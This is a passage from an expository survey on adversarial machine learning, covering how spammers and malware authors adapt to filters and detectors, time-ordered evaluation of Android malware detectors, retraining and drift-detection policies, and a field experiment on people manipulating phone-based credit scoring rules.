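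The sender and the filter form the shortest kind of cycle. The sender adds "meeting" because the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The word then becomes common in spam, so the next model stops treating it that way. The sender drops the word, it disappears from spam, and one round later the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again. The host and parasite types cycled far more slowly because their shares changed gradually, whereas here both sides switch completely in a single round.

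The filter built to anticipate the sender still did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but that advantage came from advance knowledge of how the sender would choose his words.

### What the sender has to know

Dalvi and colleagues' model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the sender knows every weight in the filter. They concede this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied a sender who has to learn about the filter before he can attack it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear filters, which include naive Bayes, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data.

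A spammer can learn about a linear filter's weights by opening an account with the mail provider and sending himself test messages. Once he has a message that the filter only just blocks, he can add one word at a time and see which additions get it delivered. Each test reveals something about a single word's weight, and because the filter adds the weights together, what he learns from one message carries over to the next. It is therefore more reasonable than it looks to assume that the sender knows the filter perfectly, but the assumption that the provider knows the spammer's costs is harder to defend, because those costs are private and the provider has no similar way to test for them.

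### How long filter rules lasted

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied what real spammers had done in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They ran a fixed set of SpamAssassin rules over several years of archived spam and tracked the share of each month's messages that each rule matched. Each rule tests for one trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and carries a score. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of the rules that match and usually treats a total above 5 as spam. Because the rules stayed the same, any trend in the matches had to come from changes in the spam.

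Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated Pu and Webb's study on mail received in South Africa, and their paper, *Spam Construction Trends*, also gives the original study's counts. Pu and Webb's study covered an average of 38,889 spam messages a month and 495 rules. Matches for 236 rules (48%) fell to zero or nearly zero, which Pu and Webb called extinction. Another 64 rules (13%) still matched at a sustained rate at the end, which they called co-existence. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated or mixed the two patterns.

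Irwin and Friedman's own sample contained 169,274 spams from July 2003 to August 2007. They classified 51% of their rules as extinct, close to the original figure, but 31% as co-existing, more than twice the original share. The agreement on extinction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting rules into groups. Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, and theirs also classified rules as extinct if they had hardly ever matched anything. A rule with no match in the final month could not count as co-existing either. Their sample averaged only 3,385 messages a month, so a trick that spammers used steadily in one message in 5,000 had an even chance of being absent from the final month. Some of the rules classified as extinct probably still matched spam that the sample missed.

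*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) reports Pu and Webb's explanations for why some spam tricks declined and others persisted. In 2003 many spammers used HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, to break up suspicious words so that only the human reader saw them whole. These tricks declined slowly from the end of that year, which Pu and Webb attributed to filters that had learned to detect them. Illegal characters in the subject line remained common even though filters detected them too, and Pu and Webb suggested that some condition in the environment allowed them to persist.

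Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against the HTML tricks in a June 2004 release, and took this as support for Pu and Webb. But the decline had started about six months earlier, so that release cannot have triggered it, though other filters may have.

### Old filters against new spam

In what amounts to a time-shift test, Calais Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that arrived between 1998 and 2010. They switched off the rules that depend on outside blacklists, because past versions of those lists were not always available, and compared the releases on message content alone.

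The rules introduced in each release matched the most spam around the year of that release and less afterwards. The 2009 release was the exception, probably because spammers had not yet had time to react. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the 2007 release matched the most rules of any release in more than 65% of spam messages from 2006, but in less than 30% of those from 2007. They concluded that spammers drop a tactic once a new release detects it.

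That may well be right, but the same curves would appear if spammers ignored filters. Developers write rules against the tricks that are common at the time, and a trick chosen at its peak tends to become less common afterward. The 2007 release also fell behind partly because the 2009 release was built on spam from the years in between. To isolate spammers' response to the rules, someone would have to compare tricks that received a rule with equally common tricks that did not, much as Chen and colleagues compared published predictors of stock returns with unpublished ones.

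Spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and 2004 allows a rough comparison of two tricks, one easier to detect than the other. Some spammers wrote ordinary letters as numeric HTML codes, which are rare in legitimate mail, and they gave up the trick soon after filters began to look for it. Others split words with invisible tags, which was harder to detect and became more common over the same period. General changes in fashion would not explain why spammers dropped the easily detected trick and kept the other.

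Not all spam changes quickly. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis by T. Sullivan that ran SpamAssassin on 2,500 spams and reduced the results to two dimensions. The dimension that stayed constant over time held 70% of the information, and the one that changed held 16%. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. In Calais Guerra and colleagues' own data, 41% of messages belonged to a "classical" group that every release, including the oldest, detected fairly well. They suggest that these messages named products such as Viagra without disguise. Some senders may have used old bulk-mail software, and others may have believed the old methods still worked.

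Classical spam still made up about a fifth of the total in 2010. A filter therefore faces many senders who adapt at different speeds, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' model has a single sender who always plays his best response. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter tuned only to the newest tricks may let old ones back in, so they suggest combining old and new filters. This may have happened in their data, where the kind of spam that the 2007 release detected best became more common again in 2010, possibly because spammers had noticed that the 2009 release was weaker against it.

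All these studies used only spam, so they did not measure how often the rules matched legitimate mail. We therefore cannot tell from them whether later releases kept up with spammers by blocking more legitimate mail.

### Which rules lasted

Calais Guerra and colleagues list the rules whose matches fell most after their release and those whose matches rose most. Some examples from both lists:

| What the rule matched | Year of release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
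|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sending computer named by four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug names | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

Spammers could easily give up the first three features. A forged message number or a malformed date comes from a flaw in the software that sends the spam, so one correction removes it from millions of messages without changing the sales pitch. Those features might have disappeared even without filters, as spammers bought better software. Drug names are harder to give up because a seller of pills has to tell people what he sells. However, the drug rule had been out for less than a year when the data ended, so its persistence is weak evidence of this.

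Half of the ten most persistent rules tested the greeting in which a computer gives its name when it delivers mail to another. Many spammers were sending through botnets, networks of hijacked home computers, and home computers often have names made up of their numerical internet addresses. Replacing those machines with respectable mail servers would have been expensive, but the greeting is only text, and a spammer could have programmed the machines to give a false name. Matches would also have risen simply because spammers were moving to botnets.

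The difficulty of changing a feature fits much of the list but doesn't explain all of it. Spammers don't need illegal characters in a subject line to make a sales pitch, yet that trick became more common for years after SpamAssassin had a rule against it. A rule may also last because its score is low. If a match adds only a little to a message's total, the sender has little reason to remove the feature that triggers it.

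Some researchers tried to build filters on features that spammers would find hard to change. Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, analyzed more than 10 million spams collected over 18 months to find out which internet addresses and hijacked computers they came from. Feamster told Georgia Tech that "content filters are fighting a losing battle" because spammers can change their wording more easily than engineers can build filters, whereas network properties are harder to change. Spammers can still change these properties by renting hijacked computers and switching addresses when their old ones are blacklisted.

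*Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information* (Webb, 2008) proposed using features other than text, such as the web addresses in a message, and giving evidence of spam and evidence of honesty different weights. In the example with the pills, if innocent words counted half as much, "meeting" and "attached" would lower the score by 1.5 instead of 3, and the filter would still block the message. But it would also block more honest messages that contained a suspicious word.

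### Why spam persists

Spam persisted despite all this filtering. Irwin and Friedman cite estimates that up to 80% of attempted emails were spam at the time of their study. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) examined 5.1 million spams from 1998 to 2013 and found that the spam business was changing rather than dying out. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project that was not peer reviewed, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed substantially over two years in which both the filter and the spam evolved. This result is consistent with Red Queen dynamics, but it is equally consistent with neither side's changes having made much difference.

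Filter owners accept some missed spam because they consider losing an honest message worse. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking an honest message from 10 to 1,000, their ordinary filter missed 165 of the 481 spams instead of 94, before the sender had changed anything. The right threshold also depends on the share of spam in all mail. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued from several data sets that this share varies significantly over time, so even a filter that nobody tries to evade needs adjusting.

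What gets through can be enough to live on. Let b be the share of spam that filters block, r the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, g the spammer's earnings per sale and c his cost per message sent. He makes money as long as

(1 − b) × r × g > c

Suppose a spammer makes one sale for every 10,000 messages delivered, earns $25 per sale, and pays $10 to send a million messages. If filters block 99% of a mailing of 10 million, 100,000 messages arrive, ten people buy, and he takes in $250 from a mailing that cost $100. If filters block more than 99.6%, he loses money however many messages he sends. A small improvement in a filter that is already very good can therefore matter more than a large improvement in a poor one.

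In the same example, if a new rule raises the blocked share to 99.9%, the spammer sells to one person and loses $75. Paying someone $50 to rewrite the message would restore his sales and leave him $100 ahead, and the $50 would matter little on a mailing ten times as large. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the sender pays for every message he alters, but a real spammer writes a disguise once and copies it. A disguise reduces his profit on every message only if it puts readers off, or if each message needs something he cannot copy, such as a sending address that is not yet on any blacklist.

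The latest of these records ends in 2013, before language models could write a different message for every recipient, so none of them describes today's spam. Rewording a message with a language model takes very little effort, so rules about wording should now go out of date faster than they did for Pu and Webb. Language models do less to lower the cost of the computers that send spam, and the recipient still has to understand what is for sale.

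## Malware detectors tested on later years

Malware is software written to do harm, such as an app that secretly sends premium-rate text messages. Malware archives are dated, like spam archives, and many also hold harmless programs from the same months. Researchers can therefore count how many harmless programs an aging detector flags, which was not possible in the studies of SpamAssassin. Much of the evidence concerns Android apps, because a public archive called AndroZoo holds millions of them with dates and antivirus verdicts.

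### How random splits hide decay

Papers on malware detection have reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such scores were due in large part to how researchers divided their data.

Researchers usually test malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all their apps, split them into ten equal parts, train the detector on nine parts and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until each part has been the test set once. This works well if the distribution of apps never changes. But shuffling mixes the years, so a detector tested on an app from 2014 may have trained on apps from 2016.

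Malware comes in families of close relatives, and one relative in the training data may be enough for a detector to identify the rest. Even if a family has only five members and a random split puts one of them in the test set, the chance that the other four are all there too is about 1 in 10,000. The detector has therefore almost always been trained on at least one member of the family. In real use, a detector also encounters new families with no relatives in its training data, and a random split cannot measure how well it detects them.

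### Three rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for dividing the data. The first is that every training app must be older than every test app.

The second is that the harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates. If the harmless apps are all newer than the malicious ones, a detector can score well by telling new apps from old. It might learn, for instance, that an app is harmless if it uses a function Android introduced last year.

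The third rule is that the share of malware in the test must match the share in the real world. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. Some earlier tests had used a much higher share, which inflates F1. A detector that flags every app has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of malware, so its F1 is 0.95 when 90% of the test apps are malicious and 0.18 when 10% are.

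### Area under time

A detector tested this way has a separate F1 for each month, and Pendlebury and colleagues condense the series into one number, called area under time (AUT). Let f(k) be the score in month k and N the number of months. Then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

Area under time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector's F1 over five months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The averages of neighboring months are 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 2.60, so the AUT is 2.60/4 = 0.65.

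Detectors that decline differently can have the same AUT. A second detector with scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.60 also has an AUT of 0.65. A company should prefer the first detector if it retrains every two months, but the second if it retrains twice a year.

### What happened to published detectors

Pendlebury and colleagues used their rules to test two well-known detectors on a set of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests, much as a naive Bayes filter adds up weights for words. MaMaDroid uses the pattern of which functions in an app call which others. The table shows both detectors' F1 scores when the training and test data each contained 10% malware.

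| How the apps were divided | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors do worst in the last row, which follows all three rules. But with 90% malware in training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 on the time-ordered test, about what a detector that flagged everything would score. The unrealistic share of malware hid almost all of the decay.

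The first, second and fourth rows also serve as a rough time-shift test. Both detectors did best on apps from their own period, worse on earlier apps and worst on later ones. Escalation would produce some of this asymmetry, but so would old malware families that stay in circulation, since they would still appear in the training data of a detector trained on later apps.

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested a deep neural network that used the same features as Drebin. Over the 24 months its AUT for F1 was 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Drebin was ahead in the first few months and then fell behind. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that simple linear models like Drebin's put too much weight on a few features that are very informative at first but may soon become obsolete.

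Training MaMaDroid on equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps raised its F1 score to 0.53 without any newer data. It then missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, or from about 0.4% to 6.4% of the harmless apps in the test. An app store using this version would wrongly block many more harmless apps, despite its much higher F1 score.

### Never retrain, retrain on schedule, or wait for drift

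Time-ordered tests can also compare ways of keeping a detector up to date. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared retraining policies in 400 experiments on Android malware. They took the five largest families in a public collection and trained models to tell one family from another. In each pair, they sorted one family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, so that this family changed over time while the other stayed the same.

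They kept the first batch's model throughout in 80 experiments, trained a new one for every batch in another 80, and waited for a drift alarm in the remaining 240, in which they tried three drift detectors:

- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of one batch and raises an alarm when the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside changes too much.
- A clustering method groups the samples of neighboring batches and raises an alarm when the groups become noticeably more or less distinct.
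- A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy estimates how likely it is that two batches come from the same distribution.

None of the three requires knowing a sample's family. The table shows average results for a small neural network, which was the most accurate model when retrained for every batch. The last column converts the reported savings into models per 100 batches.

| Policy | Accuracy | Models trained per 100 batches |
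|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 1 |
| Retrain for every batch | 96.7% | 100 |
| Retrain on drift, one-class machine | 94.9% | about 35 |
| Retrain on drift, clustering | 94.8% | about 42 |
| Retrain on drift, statistical test | 93.8% | about 31 |

Waiting for an alarm before retraining therefore lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points but required about 60 to 70% fewer new models. Retraining improved accuracy for all four model types. The worst averaged 93.3% when retrained for every batch, while the best averaged 84.2% when never retrained.

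The 82.5% accuracy understates the decay because half of the test samples in each batch came from the family that never changed. If the old model still classified all of those correctly, it classified only 65% of the samples from the changing family correctly.

In other ways, the experiments make retraining look better than it would in practice. Each new model was trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and tested on the next 20, as if labels for the first 30 were available immediately. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned each model on its own test samples, because they had too few to set any aside for tuning, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The experiments included no harmless apps, so they don't measure how many false alarms each policy would cause. The researchers report cost as the number of models trained, but a security company probably spends more on labeling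 samples. If the company labels only the samples it retrains on, though, its labeling costs should fall in about the same proportion as the number of models trained.

### Paying experts to label a few samples

Active learning reduces the labeling further by having experts label only the samples likely to improve the detector most. The most popular method picks the samples whose classification is least certain, since those lie closest to the detector's boundary between harmless and malicious.

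Pendlebury and colleagues applied this method to Drebin and MaMaDroid for each month of the two test years. The table gives the resulting AUT for F1.

| Share of apps labeled each month | Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

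For Drebin, labeling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labeling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, labeling the 1% (709 apps) would take about nine days, while labeling all 71,988 would take about 900, longer than the two-year test period.

They also tried quarantining apps with uncertain classifications for later inspection instead of training on them. Drebin's score rose to 0.72, but 10,283 apps were quarantined. MaMaDroid's score fell to 0.28 even with 3,595 apps quarantined, so apps with uncertain classifications were not the main source of its mistakes.

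That result points to a weakness in active learning too. If a detector classifies a malicious app as harmless with high confidence, the app never reaches an expert, so the detector never learns from the mistake. Malware writers who want their apps to evade detection for longer therefore have reason to make them look ordinary as well as harmless.

### Detectors that label their own training data

Labeling takes less work if the detector does it. The detector classifies new apps and is then retrained as if its classifications were correct. This can work when most of them are right and the errors are scattered.

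However, a detector's mistakes about new malware cluster by family. Suppose a new family has 50 members and the detector recognizes 10 of them. It then labels the other 40 harmless. After retraining on these labels, it will probably miss the first 10 as well, and it will be more confident that the other 40 are harmless. These errors go unnoticed because the detector agrees almost perfectly with its own labels throughout. Retraining only on confident labels helps with borderline cases but not with this one.

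*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021) re-evaluated DroidEvolver, a published detector that updates itself, after removing biases from the original evaluation. The detector's performance deteriorated quickly because errors in its own labels poisoned the model.

### Written rules about behavior

Another approach is to use features that change more slowly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) examined what Windows programs did when run in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the programs could do no damage. The researchers expected behavior to remain useful longer than file features, because malware has to do certain things to achieve its purpose. Spam filters that looked for drug names relied on a similar idea.

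Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs and asked it to write detection rules. It wrote 13,998. One rule flagged changes to a computer's internet proxy settings, but 158 of 7,006 harmless programs also made such changes. The researchers kept only the 8,648 rules that worked properly and flagged none of those harmless programs.

They then tested the rules on programs from the following year. The F1 of an ordinary classifier using the files' features fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. Trident, which takes a majority vote among that classifier, the rules and Gemini's own classification based on the report, stayed at 0.975 without retraining. On average, it flagged 0.03% of harmless programs.

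The rules did worse without the other two votes. They flagged 1.6% of the harmless programs in later months, although Saul and colleagues had chosen them because they flagged none in the first month. Overfitting probably explains some of that increase, and changes in harmless software may explain some of it too.

Trident may not stay this steady in use, for two reasons. The test malware dates from 2019 and 2020, years before Google released Gemini 3, so Gemini may have learned about some of it from its training data, which would break the first of the TESSERACT rules. Also, nobody was using Trident to block malware during the test year, so malware authors had no reason to avoid the behaviors it checks for.

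### Keeping up with drift and resisting evasion

None of the tests so far included an attacker trying to defeat the detector under test. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) added one in *REPLICANT*. The program of the same name learns by trial and error how to disguise Android malware from detectors, and they used it both to attack detectors and to train them.

The researchers compared active learning, with 400 labels a month, and adversarial training, in which a detector learns from disguised malware with correct labels. Over three years, they measured F1 on ordinary apps, summarized with a version of area under time, and attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that achieve their aim against a given defense. The table gives averages over the detectors in the study.

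| Training | F1 over time | Success of attacks with full access to the detector | Success of attacks that see only its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning that includes disguised malware | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

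Active learning nearly doubled F1 but barely hindered the attacks, while adversarial training stopped almost all the attacks but hardly slowed the decay. McFadden and colleagues call resistance to decay and resistance to attacks "largely orthogonal", meaning improving one does little for the other.

Adversarially trained detectors lost some of their protection when they later learned from ordinary new apps, and about one attack in five succeeded again. Retraining on ordinary and disguised samples together avoided nearly all of this loss. A company that adversarially trains its detector once and then updates it as usual could lose part of the protection without noticing, because the detector's F1 score would still look good.

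An old detector is worse at recognizing ordinary new malware and also easier to deceive with it. In another experiment, the attacks succeeded with 70% of malware from the detectors' training period, but with 95% of malware from three years later.

The low success rates in the table apply only to attackers that had stopped learning. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors against attackers who had only half of the available ways to alter an app, then gave the attackers the rest. The success rate of attacks with full access rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. The detectors had learned to resist a particular set of changes, and they became less resistant as that set grew. Similarly, the worms that Morran and colleagues exposed to bacteria faced a much easier test when the bacteria stayed fixed than when they evolved.

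Hardening also reduced ordinary performance, lowering average F1 in the first month after training from 0.80 to 0.75. The results for later years are also based on F1, which combines precision and recall, so they do not show how many more harmless apps the hardened detectors flagged.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a Windows malware detector designed to keep up with drift using few labels. Without extra protection, the detector failed against every attack by an opponent who knew its inner workings and against 13% of attacks by an opponent who could only query it. The 100% failure rate probably exaggerates the practical danger, because those attacks changed the numbers the detector takes as input, and the changed numbers need not correspond to a program that runs.

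Additional training reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%. But protecting a detector against one kind of attack did not protect it against the other. Li and colleagues could also reduce the second rate to 3.2%, but this required nearly 77 times as much training and caused a 32 to 44% drop in malware detection. A detector is probably worse overall if it loses a third of its ordinary detections in order to stop a few more disguised programs.

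### Attacks on drift detectors

If retraining depends on a drift detector, an attacker may try to deceive the detector as well as the classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested a classifier with a drift detector that usually sent the 500 most unusual programs each month to a human analyst. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the program harmless and the drift detector did not select it for inspection.

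A classifier combined with a drift detector called CADE was sometimes harder to evade than the classifier alone. Larger changes to a malicious program generally fooled the classifier more often. With CADE in place, they could lower the attacker's success rate, because the changed program no longer resembled anything in the training data. The attacker had to make the program look harmless while keeping it similar to programs in that data.

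This protection depends on how the drift detector measures strangeness. CADE measures how far a program is from typical examples of each class. Transcendent, another detector, measures how far it is from the boundary between the classes, so it could accept a program that CADE would flag. Yang and colleagues also tried planting doctored samples in the training data, and here too adding more sometimes made the attack less successful.

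The arrangement requires a lot of human work. The 500 inspections covered about 8% of the month's Windows programs in one data set and 12% of the Android apps in the other. A company that can inspect 80 a day would need more than six days each month. Yang and colleagues also assume that the analyst recognizes every malicious program he inspects. The drift detectors did not face an attacker who had spent months studying them, so the results suggest only that a second, differently built check can make an attack harder.

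### How much of the decay is a response to detectors?

Malware authors respond to detectors. Saul and colleagues cite research that found developers often test early versions of their malware against public scanning tools and revise them before release. McFadden and colleagues say that drift in malware is at least partly linked to evasion, since authors change their programs both to avoid detection and to improve them. Neither group estimates how much of the decay each motive explains.

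The decay in the TESSERACT experiments cannot be a response to the detectors tested, because nobody used Pendlebury and colleagues' copies of Drebin and MaMaDroid, trained on apps from 2014, to block malware in 2015. In the terms used for the bank's filter, the experiments measure accuracy on Q, the data that arise when a rule is fitted but never deployed. Q still reflects adversaries' behavior here, because malware authors were already responding to commercial antivirus products, some of which look for similar features. The experiments leave out only the extra response that a new detector would provoke once in use, so they probably understate how fast it would decay.

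The labels also hide some of the malware writers' adaptation. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. A malicious app that deceived every product therefore counts as harmless, and a detector that passes it is scored as correct. They left out the roughly 13% of apps that one to three products flagged, which makes the labels more reliable but probably excludes some malware whose disguise partly worked.

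Some of the decay must come from ordinary change in software. Android gains new functions, and developers of both harmless and malicious apps start using them. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier study to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. Windows malware writers face detectors too, so it isn't obvious why adapting to detectors would cause faster decay on Android. Faster change in Android itself could explain the difference, although the data sets and features also differed.

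Over the two test years, Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps, more than half of the total, but flagged only 965 harmless ones, about 1.5%. Nine in ten apps in its training data were harmless, so Drebin may tend to classify any unfamiliar app as harmless. If so, it would classify unfamiliar harmless apps correctly however much they had changed, and the gap between the two error rates would not show that only malware had changed.

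In *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* (2018), Harang and Ducau tried to measure directly how fast malware changes. They used trained models to track how much it changed over time, as old campaigns ended, new ones began and malware authors modified those that continued. Their measure does not depend on one detector's score, but it cannot show why malware changes, because it registers a change both when a criminal drops an unprofitable campaign and when one tries to evade a detector.

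An antivirus company could estimate how much accuracy a detector loses because malware writers adapt to it. It would build two equally accurate detectors that rely on different features, deploy one, and run the other privately on the same incoming programs. If the deployed detector lost accuracy faster, the difference would be an estimate of the effect of adaptation. The company would have to repeat the test with the roles reversed, since one set of features may simply age faster. It would also need labels from a source other than the deployed detector, or it would not count the malware that detector missed.

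## Scoring rules that the people scored learn to satisfy

Ordinary people adapt to learned rules too. Someone who wants a loan may change how he uses his phone if he thinks the lender's app tracks it, even if he intends to repay. Researchers can study this response more directly than a malware writer's, because they can recruit people, randomly assign rules to them and ask them for the right answers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

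### An app that paid people to look rich

At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a digital credit app. These apps set loan amounts partly from data on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that paid people according to a score. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and the researchers collected each person's actual income in a survey at enrollment.

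In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior, so the researchers could observe their normal phone use. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one behavior, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, with the behavior and the rate chosen at random. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners.

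The random rewards allowed the researchers to estimate how hard each behavior is to change. They assumed that changing a behavior from its usual level x₀ to a new level x has a cost of

½c(x − x₀)²

where a larger c means that the behavior is harder to change. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model paid a fixed price per added word, but here each further text is more trouble than the last. If a rule pays w per text, a person keeps adding texts until the next one is more trouble than it is worth, so

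x = x₀ + w/c

An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. A large response to a small reward means a low c. People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

### A standard rule and one that expects manipulation

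Björkegren and colleagues then built two kinds of rule, each limited to three behaviors so that participants could understand it. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops the less useful features. It chooses its weights to fit the way people normally behave. The robust rule chooses them to fit the way people would behave once the rule was in force. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the rule simple, for a single behavior it minimizes the average of

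[y − a − w(x₀ + w/c)]²

where y is the payment that a person's true income warrants, a is a constant and w is the weight on the behavior. Without the term w/c, this is ordinary regression. The table shows the weights in the two rules for income.

| Behavior | Estimated c | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
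| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so both rules rewarded calls and penalized outgoing texts. But c is about 17 times as large for calls as for outgoing texts. According to the formula, the standard rule would lead a person to make one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule puts less weight on outgoing texts, so the same person would send only three fewer.

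The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard or robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed its weights and provided a calculator for trying out different behaviors. The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in a week's payment for rules that predicted income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
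|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Paid by the rule, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Paid by the rule, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule was slightly worse on normal behavior, but its error was 13% lower when both rules were disclosed. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a designer who discloses the robust rule has only about 8% more error than one who keeps the standard rule secret. Compared with the secret robust rule, the increase is 13%. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, gives 9.3% instead of 8%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

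Because people were assigned to rules at random, a holiday that changed everyone's phone use would affect people under both rules, so it could not explain why one did better. The bank with the fraud filter had no such comparison. The comparison between secret and disclosed rules is a little weaker, because the researchers did not assign anyone to a secret rule after they had seen a disclosed rule for the same trait, so secret weeks tended to come earlier.

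The rules predicted some traits very poorly even without manipulation. The three-behavior rule for income explained less than 2% of the variation between people, and the one for intelligence less than 1%. Only the rule for phone activity did well, explaining 62%, and that trait is itself calculated from phone use. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation adds error to payments, but gives little evidence of how much accuracy a good predictor of income would lose.

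It is also unclear how well people manipulated the rules. Those paid to look like high earners without seeing the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites other recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from the best response that most models assume. Secrecy may have worked in Nairobi partly because participants guessed wrong, but borrowers who share what they learn for years would probably guess better.

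### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about policy in 1975. It is now known as Goodhart's law, and its usual form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In line with this, the standard rule in Kenya got worse when it became a target, but how much worse depends on how people differ.

Suppose a lender uses weekly phone calls to tell high earners, who make 50, from low earners, who make 40. If everyone adds 10 calls to get a better score, the lender can raise its cutoff by 10 and separate the groups as well as before. The only loss is the time people spent on the extra calls. If only some low earners add 10 calls, the lender can no longer tell them from high earners. But if high earners find it easier to add calls, and add 20 while low earners add 5, the gap grows from 10 calls to 25 and the measure improves. Björkegren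 and colleagues found all three effects in their model. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency, which is strongest when the people who should score low find it easiest to raise their scores.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game much like the one between the spammer and the filter. One player, Jury, designs a classifier, and the other, Contestant, may then change his features at a cost to get a better result. Jury tries to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features, knowing that he will respond in whatever way serves him best.

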